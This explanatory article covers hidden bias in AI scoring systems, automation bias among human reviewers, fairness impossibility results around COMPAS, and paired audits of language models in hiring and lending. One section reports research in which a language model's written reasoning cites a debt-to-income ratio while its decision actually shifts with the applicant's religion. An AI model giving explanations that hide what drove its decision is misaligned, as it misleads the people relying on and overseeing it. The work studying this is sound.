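# Hidden bias in AI systems and its influence on the people who review their outputs

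## What hidden bias and automation bias are

An AI system that scores people or cases has a hidden bias if it treats some of them differently from others in a way its makers did not intend and its users have not detected. Organisations usually guard against faulty outputs by having a person review them, often before they take effect. But people who work with automated advice tend to follow it instead of checking for themselves, even when contrary evidence is available. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. A reviewer who simply follows the system passes on its hidden bias. Both problems can arise wherever people use advice from software to make decisions, as in hiring, lending, medicine and the courts.

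### From application to decision

Hiring offers a well-documented case. The company pymetrics sold screening algorithms to large employers, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on its records of about four million applications from 2018 to 2022. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games on the pymetrics site, which are meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each position, pymetrics builds a model using at least 50 people who currently hold the role as examples of success and random profiles from its database as the contrast. The model turns an applicant's play into a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 becomes "recommend" and a score below it "do not recommend".

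Suppose she scores 0.46. The recruiter sees the label beside her name and decides whom to interview from the 2,404 applications that an average position attracts. He could still interview her, but he probably won't. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to a rejection because nobody can review that many applications by hand.

Bias can enter this process through the model, which may have learned to give lower scores to the way people like her play the games. It can also enter when the recruiter decides, since he may have preferences of his own or may accept the score despite contrary evidence in her CV. He may check the score only superficially even when he has easy access to the material for a better check. AI Recruiter, an automated interviewer from the company micro1, gives recruiters a score from 0 to 100 and a link to the video and transcript of the interview,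 but *Better Together* (2025) reports that recruiters typically do not use the link.

Still, the recruiter is the usual safeguard. This is a form of human oversight, which means that a person can check, change or reject an AI system's output before or after it takes effect. Oversight is appealing because a person can consider facts the model never had and can be held accountable for the decision. The European Union's AI Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses, and its Article 14 calls for human oversight of such systems. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard pipeline in which software extracts the contents of each CV, scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist, while human staff make the final decision for the sake of accountability and compliance.

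*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) disputes an assumption behind all of this, that the reviewer can tell a bad score from a good one. It concludes from the research that people often defer to automated systems and typically override them in the wrong cases. If that is right, having a recruiter review a biased model's scores could leave the bias unchanged or make it worse.

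### Bias, unfairness and illegality

Researchers who test AI systems often need a more neutral meaning of "bias" than the everyday one, which is an accusation. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic shift in decisions caused by the presence or absence of some attribute in the input. A single strange decision is not a bias in this sense. Researchers can establish the cause with a paired test, in which they give the system two inputs that differ in one attribute and compare the outputs. Records of systems in use seldom allow such a test, so the definition also has to include shifts that are merely associated with an attribute.

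The size of a bias does not determine whether it is unfair. A model that prefers applicants with better English is biased by English proficiency. That preference may be reasonable for a translation job and hard to defend for a shelf-stacking job, even if the measured shift is the same in both.

Illegality is a further question again, with its own tests. US employment practice starts from the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome. Dividing a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group gives its impact ratio. There is adverse impact when the ratio falls below 0.8 and the gap is also statistically significant, which means that a statistic called z reaches at least 1.96:

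z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates of the two groups, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each, and p is the selection rate of both groups together. If a model recommends 60 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.75 and z is 2.12, so the position shows adverse impact. Adverse impact is only a reason for scrutiny, because an employer may be able to justify the test as necessary for the job. A ratio of 0.85 also does not prove that a model is fair.

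### Where the bias comes from

Unrepresentative data is the most familiar source of hidden bias. A model learns best about the cases it has seen most. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of a credit model trained on data with few gig workers. The model labels an applicant high-risk because her income fluctuates, although that pattern is legitimate for her line of work.

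A model can also inherit bias from the outcome it is trained to predict. Employers want to predict who will do the job well, but their records show whom they hired. The pymetrics method uses current employees as its examples of success. If an employer's past hiring was biased towards one group, those examples will be too, and a model that reproduces them accurately will reproduce the bias, however much data of the same kind it is trained on.

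Deleting race or sex from the inputs often fails because of proxies, which are features that stand in for others. A postcode may stand in for race, for example, or medical spending for illness. Some proxies are easy to spot, such as a first name or softball among the hobbies on a CV, but others are not. The pymetrics games do not overtly contain demographic information, and the company tried to remove bias from each model it produced, but Bommasani and colleagues still found adverse impact by race for some positions.

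Language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in response to a prompt, can also pick up bias from a later stage of training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to give answers that people or automated graders prefer, which can leave it with preferences that nobody wrote down. In the hiring task of Arcuschin and colleagues, several models slightly favoured female candidates and candidates with Black-sounding names, typically by three to five percentage points. Copying past discrimination against those groups would produce the opposite bias. Later training aimed at preventing discrimination is a plausible explanation, but tests of a model's outputs cannot show which stage of training was responsible.

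### Why a bias stays hidden

Often nobody has the data to check for adverse impact. Computing an impact ratio requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to, and in the pymetrics records race is missing for about 60% of applicants, partly because employers decide whether the company may ask. If only 40 of the 100 applicants in each group for the position above stated their race, and the selection rates stayed at 60% and 45%, the impact ratio would still be 0.75, but z would drop from 2.12 to 1.34. The result would no longer meet the standard for adverse impact, even though the model had treated the same people in the same way.

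Averages can hide a bias even where the labels exist. Researchers from pymetrics had checked selection rates across all applications together and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. The model recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. But US guidelines apply to each job separately, and when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in roughly one in ten. Pooling had hidden these gaps by averaging them with smaller gaps in other positions.

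Hidden bias can also involve attributes that nobody thought to test. Audits tend to begin with race and sex because law and history draw attention to them. Arcuschin and colleagues instead used a program to generate candidate attributes, and it detected shifts tied to Spanish fluency, English proficiency and the formality of the applicant's writing. Earlier manual analysis had not covered any of these.

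A language model's stated reasoning, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step explanation it writes before its answer, and it is an unreliable guide to what influenced that answer. An unverbalized bias is an influence on the model's decisions that the stated reasoning does not cite as a reason. In one example from Arcuschin and colleagues, two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved one and rejected the other, and both times its explanation was about the same debt-to-income ratio. A loan officer who read only one of the explanations would have found nothing odd in it.

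### Automation bias

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In *Electronic Checklists* (1992), Mosier, Palmer and Degani gave pilots an engine emergency in a simulator. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of the pilots using it did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. Later in the decade, in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave the definition that most later work cites, describing automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They also named the two kinds of error that result. Their pilots tended to "remember" cues that they expected but that had not been there, which is a reason to be cautious when reviewers say, even sincerely, that they checked.

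A commission error is acting on wrong advice. A recruiter makes one by rejecting a strong applicant because of a low score, even though her excellent work samples are on the same screen. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the recruiter fails to notice that a recommended applicant lacks a required licence. Both matter to people affected by a biased system, since bias can lead the system to give bad advice or fail to give a warning.

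In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on this research, Skitka measured both errors in 80 students doing a simplified flying task. Half had an automated aid, which failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these events on average, compared with 0.18 for students watching the same gauges without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the experimenters had told them that the aid could err and the gauges could not. The group with the aid still did better over the whole session, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the group without it. Automation bias can therefore occur even when a tool improves overall results.

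Researchers disagree about what causes automation bias. Mosier and Skitka saw it as a mental shortcut that saves effort, while others attribute it to too much trust in the machine. The students in Skitka's study fit the first explanation better. They guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, and still followed its bad instructions most of the time. But they were students doing a monitoring task, and trust may matter more when a professional asks an AI system for a judgement. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, cite evidence of automation bias outside aviation, in AI-assisted medical diagnosis, with a size that appears to vary by task, interface and accountability.

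Automation bias is closely related to complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less carefully, and so detecting its malfunctions less often, than one would under manual control. Automation bias shows in a person's decisions rather than in their monitoring. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, report that researchers disagree about whether the two are distinct, and they themselves use the terms interchangeably.

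Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias differently, into weak and strong forms. In the weak form, a person follows the system without consulting accessible evidence against it. In the strong form, the person has considered that evidence and follows the system anyway. A recruiter who never opens the interview transcript may show the weak form, while one who reads it, judges the applicant good and still defers to the system's low score shows the strong form. Making evidence easier to see should help only the first recruiter.

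One objection is that the strong form of automation bias may not be a bias at all, because it seems sensible for someone unsure of her own judgement to defer to a system she knows is usually right. Jovchevski and colleagues answer with the example of a loan officer who knows that the credit model's data included few gig workers, but defers to it on a gig worker's application because it has generally served him well. He ignored a specific reason for doubt. The answer works for that officer, but only because he knew about the defect. If the bias were hidden, his deference might be quite reasonable, and the applicant would still lose the loan. Jovchevski and colleagues also accept that evidence does not count as accessible if a person has no realistic time to examine it, so a recruiter facing 2,404 applications may be free of automation bias and still approve whatever the model produces.

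Experiments usually record behaviour rather than a state of mind. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Both are behaviours, whereas trust is an attitude, and a person can rely on a system without trusting it much. Over-reliance is broader than automation bias because it includes people who had no contrary evidence to consult, but many studies use the terms as synonyms. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, counted any acceptance of wrong advice as automation bias. It found this in 9% of trials among the public and 3.9% among the cadets. In both groups people rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, so we should not assume that the typical reviewer approves whatever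 the AI produces.

Selective adherence, by contrast, means following AI advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes or prefers. A reviewer's overall override rate will not reveal it. A recruiter who accepts low scores for one group but questions them for another may have an ordinary override rate, and his decisions can be biased even if the scores were not.

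## What can be worked out before any data are collected

Anyone who checks a system for bias has to choose what to compare between groups. Several comparisons seem reasonable, but in most real settings no system can treat groups equally on all of them. Algebra alone is enough to prove this, though many people first heard of the problem through a dispute about a tool that American courts use.

### The COMPAS dispute

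The company Northpointe makes COMPAS, which estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It turns a questionnaire, which does not ask about race, into a score from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out a test that the news organisation ran in 2016 on defendants from Broward County, Florida. ProPublica treated any score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and checked who had a new arrest within two years:

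| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No new arrest, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they went on to reoffend and found that COMPAS's errors favoured white defendants in both groups. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants as higher risk (the false positive rate). Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk (the false negative rate).

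Northpointe instead looked at how often defendants with a given rating reoffended. Among defendants rated higher-risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. When this share, called the positive predictive value, is about equal across groups, a tool has predictive parity, and a judge can read its rating the same way whichever group the defendant belongs to. ProPublica answered that a tool can serve its customers, mainly judges, well and still look very different to the defendants it wrongly classifies.

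According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), an error in building ProPublica's dataset inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity that ProPublica reported remains.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the two sides' figures depend on each other:

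FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, PPV is the positive predictive value, and p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. The equation holds for any group and any yes-or-no prediction. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.5, a tool with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 flags 300 of the 500 who reoffend. Those 300 must be 60% of all the people it flags, so it also flags 200 of the 500 who do not reoffend, and the false positive rate is 0.40. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.3, a tool with the same PPV and FNR flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and 120 of the 700 others, so the false positive rate is 0.17.

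In the Broward County data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Because of this difference, equal predictive values for the two groups (predictive parity) guaranteed unequal error rates, regardless of which questions Northpointe included in its questionnaire. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping predictive parity, would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend, up from 28%. She suggests that it may sometimes be better to give up predictive parity, for example by using a different cutoff for each group.

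Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem about scores that express a probability, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. The theorem concerns three conditions. The first is calibration within groups, which means that if 100 Black and 100 white defendants have a score of 0.3, about 30 in each group should reoffend. The second is that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that non-reoffenders do too. Scores can meet all three conditions only if they predict perfectly or the two groups reoffend at the same rate. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates. The proof makes no assumption about where the scores come from, so it also applies to scores assigned by people.

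How large the conflict is depends on accuracy. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. They add up the violations of Kleinberg's conditions, with suitable weights, and find that the total is fixed:

total unfairness = mean squared error × (group's share of reoffenders − group's share of non-reoffenders)

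The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting reoffending as 1 and not reoffending as 0. In the example with two groups of 1,000, the group with the higher base rate contains 500 of the 800 reoffenders and 500 of the 1,200 others, and these shares differ by 0.21. A mean squared error of 0.20 then gives a total unfairness of about 0.04. Adjusting the scores without changing their accuracy can only move unfairness from one type to another, and an adjustment that makes them less accurate increases the total. Violations in opposite directions cancel in this sum, so the total can be small even when individual violations are large.

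Adding more measures doesn't solve the problem either. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that whenever two groups' data differ, a system that passes every measure on a finite list still fails some measure that is not on it. A measure typically compares the groups' averages of some quantity, and a finite number of averages cannot fully determine a distribution. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one holds even when base rates are equal. But it counts any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness, including many differences that would trouble nobody.

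### Replies to the impossibility results

Most people who have replied accept the algebra but dispute what follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes the view that the right measure depends on the harm at stake. If a high score leads to jail, a higher false positive rate for Black defendants seems unfair to them. If it leads to helpful services, the same difference may give them no reason to complain. A mistake can also harm one group more than another, since excessive bail may be a heavier burden for people who are already disadvantaged.

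Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that most of the measures are not requirements of fairness, using an example that rules out all of them except calibration within groups. He imagines that everyone receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and then goes at random into room A or room B. A predictor reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. Nothing about this is unfair to either room. But suppose room A ends up with 12 coins marked 0.75 and 8 marked 0.125, while room B has 10 marked 0.6 and 10 marked 0.4. If the coins land heads in the proportions given on their labels, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The false positive rate is still 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rates are 10% and 40%, because room B's coins are harder to predict.

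According to one response, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Hedden's reasoning does not apply to most automated decision systems today. Hedden accepts that race, unlike a room, influences the features people have. He also allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness even if they do not amount to it. That seems the most useful position for an auditor, who can treat unequal rates as a reason to investigate.

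Other critics question the base rates. The COMPAS figures count arrests, and many people who commit crimes are never arrested. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose 40% of each group reoffends, but police arrest three quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded base rates are then 30% and 20%, and even a tool that predicts arrests perfectly will wrongly rate the first group as more likely to reoffend. All the measures in the COMPAS dispute use the recorded outcome, so none of them would reveal the mistake.

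This problem may extend to serious crimes. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that the likelihood of arrest for violent crime varies with the offender's race. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) traces the bias of COMPAS to the human decision to use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending. Analysts who cannot observe the true outcome can at least work out how wrong the labels would have to be to overturn a finding. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) provides a method for this and applies it to COMPAS.

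Base rates can also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and predictive parity can both hold if people adjust their behaviour to the decision rule. *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024) argues that society can make fairness possible over time by removing the inequalities that affect decisions. Neither approach helps a reviewer with current cases.

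### What one case can reveal

All of these measures are rates, but a reviewer usually sees one case at a time. In the earlier example, the model recommends 60 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants. If it would have recommended 60 of each without its bias, the bias accounts for 15 of the 55 Black applicants it rejected. If the bias lowers scores only slightly, those 15 are close calls, and rejecting them looks reasonable. A reviewer who knew about the bias but not whom it had affected could overturn all 55 rejections, but she would be wrong about 40 of them.

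A reviewer could tally selection rates for each group, but the tally would take a long time to become informative. With observed rates of 60% and 45%, the z statistic for adverse impact reaches 1.96 only when she has seen 86 applicants from each group. With rates of 52.5% and 47.5%, she would need 769 from each. Arcuschin and colleagues found that biases in language models can be that small, so a conscientious reviewer could easily finish a hiring round without seeing enough applicants to detect one.

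The way information is presented to a reviewer also matters. The University Record's *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them* describes experiments with a hypothetical company that discriminated against women in all ten of its departments. Some students received the data in one large table and others in a different format, which affected what they noticed. A single instance of discrimination, however blatant, was not enough for them to notice the discrimination at the company.

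Summaries can mislead people as well. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, found that judgements depend on whether people see a firm's acceptances or its rejections. People expect an even split in whichever list they see and overlook what they could infer about the other. If 100 men and 20 women apply and the firm accepts half of each, men make up 83% of the acceptances, which may look like bias against women, and 83% of the rejections, which may look like bias against men. The reviewer therefore needs to see the percentage of each group that was accepted.

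### How reliance affects the final disparity

Suppose reviewers follow the AI in a share f of cases and decide for themselves in the rest. A group's final acceptance rate is

final rate = f × AI's rate + (1 − f) × reviewers' own rate

The same formula gives the gap in acceptance rates between two groups. Suppose the AI accepts 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and the reviewers alone would accept 50% of each. The AI's 20-point gap shrinks to 18 points at f = 0.9 and to 11 points at f = 0.55. The impact ratio rises from 0.67 for the AI alone to 0.69 and 0.80 respectively, so even-handed reviewers would have to decide almost half of all cases independently to reach the four-fifths threshold. If the reviewers themselves favored group A by 10 points, the final gap at f = 0.55 would be 15.5 points instead of 11. If they favored group B by 10 points, it would be 6.5.

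Reviewers agree with the AI more often than f suggests, because people who decide for themselves often reach the AI's answer anyway. If they do so half the time, f = 0.55 produces agreement in 77.5% of cases. A follow rate reported from an experiment could be either f or the agreement rate, so it needs careful reading.

The formula also assumes that reviewers are equally willing to follow the AI regardless of the group or the advice. Selective adherence violates that assumption. Suppose a fair AI accepts half of each group, and reviewers overturn 20% of its rejections in group A and 20% of its acceptances in group B. Acceptance rises from 50% to 60% in group A and falls from 50% to 40% in group B. The reviewers have created a 20-point gap while overriding the AI in 10% of cases in both groups. An auditor would have to count overturned rejections and overturned acceptances separately to detect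 the selective adherence.

With the biased AI from the earlier example, the same habits would widen the gap from 20 points to 36. If the AI favoured group B by 20 points instead, the habits would almost cancel its bias, leaving group A ahead by 4. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) uses a formal model to reach a similar conclusion. It finds that the mathematical properties of the predictions are not enough to judge the fairness of an assisted decision, because the outcome also depends on who has authority to decide and on their beliefs, incentives and existing biases.

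### When errors are rare

It might seem that a more accurate AI would at least make the reviewer's job easier. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as signal detection, in which a person tries to tell inaccurate or unfair outputs from sound ones. Two numbers describe how well she does, the share of wrong outputs she doubts and the share of correct outputs she doubts. Suppose these are 80% and 10%, and she overrides the AI whenever she has doubts. In 1,000 yes-or-no cases, her review has these effects:

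| | AI wrong in 20% of cases | AI wrong in 2% of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors without review | 200 | 20 |
| Errors she corrects | 160 | 16 |
| Correct outputs she overturns | 80 | 98 |
| Errors after review | 120 | 102 |

She is equally skilled in both columns, but with the better AI her review leaves five times as many errors as the AI makes alone, because about six in seven of her doubts are false alarms. In general, overriding reduces errors only when she doubts more wrong outputs than correct ones. This means w × h must be greater than (1 − w) × a, where w is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, h is the share of wrong outputs she doubts, and a is the share of correct outputs she doubts.

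A sensible reviewer who gets feedback will therefore demand stronger evidence before she overrides the AI. If she doubts only 0.5% of correct outputs, the standard signal detection model implies that she will catch about a third of the wrong ones. The total falls to about 18 errors, slightly fewer than the AI makes alone, but she now misses 13 or 14 of the AI's 20 errors instead of 4. Psychologists have found a similar pattern, called the low-prevalence effect, in visual search tasks such as baggage screening, where people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

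Careful checking also takes time. If a check takes ten minutes and catches 80% of errors, the reviewer spends about an hour for each error she finds when the AI is wrong in 20% of cases. When it is wrong in 2%, she spends more than ten hours. She may reasonably decide to use her time for something else, particularly if other people suffer the consequences of the mistakes.

So deferring can be rational for a person who wants as few errors as possible. But an AI with a low average error rate can still do badly for one group. If gig workers are one in twenty applicants, a credit model that is wrong in 2% of cases overall could be wrong for 20% of gig workers and about 1% of everyone else. The reviewer in the table would do best to check the gig workers' applications and defer to the model on the rest, but she can only do that if she knows the model does badly for gig workers.

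### What theory cannot settle

Experiments and field studies are needed to estimate f, h and a for real reviewers, and to show whether their own decisions would be less biased than the AI's. A harder problem is that people may disagree about which outputs are wrong. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, human overseers are meant to protect fundamental rights as well as catch inaccuracies, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses what this means in hiring. The system's provider may have adopted a statistical measure of fairness, but EU non-discrimination law has relied more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics, and the overseer would have to follow the law. Unless people agree on the correct outcome, it is hard to tell whether a recruiter who accepts the system's recommendation has shown automation bias or made a defensible decision.

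## Testing a model for a bias one suspects

An auditor who suspects a particular bias can test for it in two standard ways. One is to run the system on cases with known answers and compare its error rates between groups. The other is a paired test, which changes one attribute of a case and leaves the rest alone to see whether the output changes. A paired test works even when people disagree about which outputs are correct, because an applicant's score, for example, should stay the same under a different name whatever the correct score is.

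### Comparing error rates between groups

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known comparison of error rates, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by sex and skin tone. Microsoft's program was wrong for 6.3% of the photographs overall, but for 20.8% of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. IBM's was wrong for 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. Checking sex and skin tone separately would have understated the problem, because the programs did worst on darker-skinned women.

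Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft and 17% for IBM. Amazon's program, which the first audit had not covered, was wrong for 31% of them. Public testing seems to have pushed the companies it named to improve and to have had less effect on their competitors.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms for *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019). False matches, in which the software takes two people for the same person, were often 10 to 100 times as common in some demographic groups as in others. Many algorithms had high false match rates for East Asian faces, but several developed in China did not, so the make-up of the training data probably matters. Some of the most accurate algorithms had almost no gap between groups when searching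 a database for a face.

This design depends on correct labels, which are much easier to get for photographs of known people than for reoffending or job performance.

### Building a paired test

Paired tests come from field studies of job discrimination. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent more than 83,000 applications to large US companies and found a gap of 2.1 points. An employer would notice the same CV arriving twice under different names, so field researchers send different CVs and assign the names at random. A language model normally keeps no memory between requests, so a tester can submit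 the same CV twice, changing only the name.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, followed the field studies closely. They tested for racial bias, using distinctively Black and white names to signal race. For each of about 6,000 real job postings, they created four pairs of candidates, matching the two in each pair on education, work history, age and sex. They told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer each candidate a phone interview. They ran 24,024 pairs on each of 14 models and counted the pairs in which the two answers differed.

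The signal could also be a pronoun, a club membership, a dialect or a plain statement of the person's race. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) combined several signals, as real CVs do. Each version had a name with a title, pronouns, a sentence about affiliations, and descriptive words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. If the output changes in a test like this, the tester cannot tell which signal was responsible, so the researchers needed a second experiment to separate the effect of the descriptive words from that of the other signals.

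Testers can easily fail to hold everything else fixed. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) at first seemed to find that rewording their instructions reversed a racial gap. But the Black and white names in that part of the test were on different applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the apparent effect fell from 0.32 points on a five-point scale to 0.01.

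Suppose a tester has run 2,500 pairs and obtained these results:

| | Black name recommended | Black name rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White name recommended | 1,270 | 130 |
| White name rejected | 70 | 1,030 |

The model recommends 56% of the CVs with white names and 53.6% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.4 points. In 2,300 pairs the name made no difference, so all the evidence about direction comes from the other 200. If those 200 differences were random, about 100 should go each way. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split departs from that:

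χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (130 − 70)² / 200 = 18

Here b and c are the numbers of pairs that differ in each direction. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in 20, and a value of at least 18 fewer than one time in 40,000. The z statistic for adverse impact ignores the pairing. On the same data it would be only 1.70 and miss the bias.

The total number of differences is a poor measure of bias, because a model may answer the same prompt differently on a second run. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a test in which a clinical AI system changed its action in 8.7% of repeats of the same prompt. Young and Matthews recommend that auditors always measure this background rate. In the example above, 200 differences in 2,500 pairs is 8%, which could all be noise if they split evenly. But an even split does not rule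 out bias, since a model could favour women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs by the same amount.

Testing many groups and models can also produce false positives. Young and Matthews described patients in pain to 24 configurations of 17 models, varying the patients' race and sex, and made 1,386 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about 69 of these would look significant even if no model had any bias. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of them was significant.

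The strength of a result like that depends on the test's sensitivity. The pain ratings were precise enough to rule out a difference of one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioid decisions, from an earlier part of the same work, were so imprecise that a gap of about 20 percentage points could have gone undetected. Vohra and Ravikiran checked the sensitivity of their test by adding artificial gaps to the data. They measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero.

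### What tests of CV screening have found

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan tested three models that convert documents into lists of numbers, so that software can measure how similar a CV is to a job description. They put different names on 554 CVs, compared the CVs with 571 job descriptions and selected the closest 10% for each job. They then tested for bias in each of the 27 combinations of model and occupation. According to their later summary, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening via language model* (2025), White-associated names had the advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Men's names had the advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men came out ahead of Black men every time. These percentages are shares of tests, so a small gap counts as much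 as a large one. The models are also old, since all three build on Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023.

In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues report a preference for women instead. They generated about 361,000 CVs with random qualifications and had five language models score them from 0 to 100. All five gave women higher scores than men, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. Compared with white men, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave Black women 0.38 points more, white women 0.22 points more and Black men 0.30 points less. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 80, the lower score would reduce a Black man's chance of an interview by 1.4 percentage points. With equal numbers of men and women, Black candidates would score only about 0.07 points below white candidates on average, so a test of race alone could easily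 have missed the bias against Black men.

In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), Rozado asked 22 models to choose between two CVs, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), the test covered 70 professions and nearly all the models preferred women. Rozado extended the method to promotions, loans, university places and other benefits in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026). Twenty models chose the woman in 56.4% of these cases. When being chosen was bad, as in a layoff or an eviction, they chose the man in 51.3% of cases. Ethnicity made almost no difference in either setting.

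Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, answered yes for white names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names, close to the gap Kline and colleagues found among employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correction for the number of models.

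The newest models in these audits showed the smallest racial gaps. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the yes-or-no decisions, the rates for Black and white names differed by about 0.2 percentage points.

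It is too early to conclude that bias is fading in general. Keita and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate a salary for each of 2,484 CVs. Every model gave the man's version a higher average estimate than the woman's, by between 1% and 2.8%. Much of the gap came from differences in the descriptive words. When both versions used the same words, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. These are older models, and the salary test was not run on the newest ones in the audits above.

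### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between model generations. Gao and colleagues tested OpenAI's models with the same prompt and CVs. The models favoured white names by 2.12 points in 2023, favoured Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no measurable gap in 2026. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the bias and then removed it. The data fit this explanation, but only one of the models tested dates from 2023.

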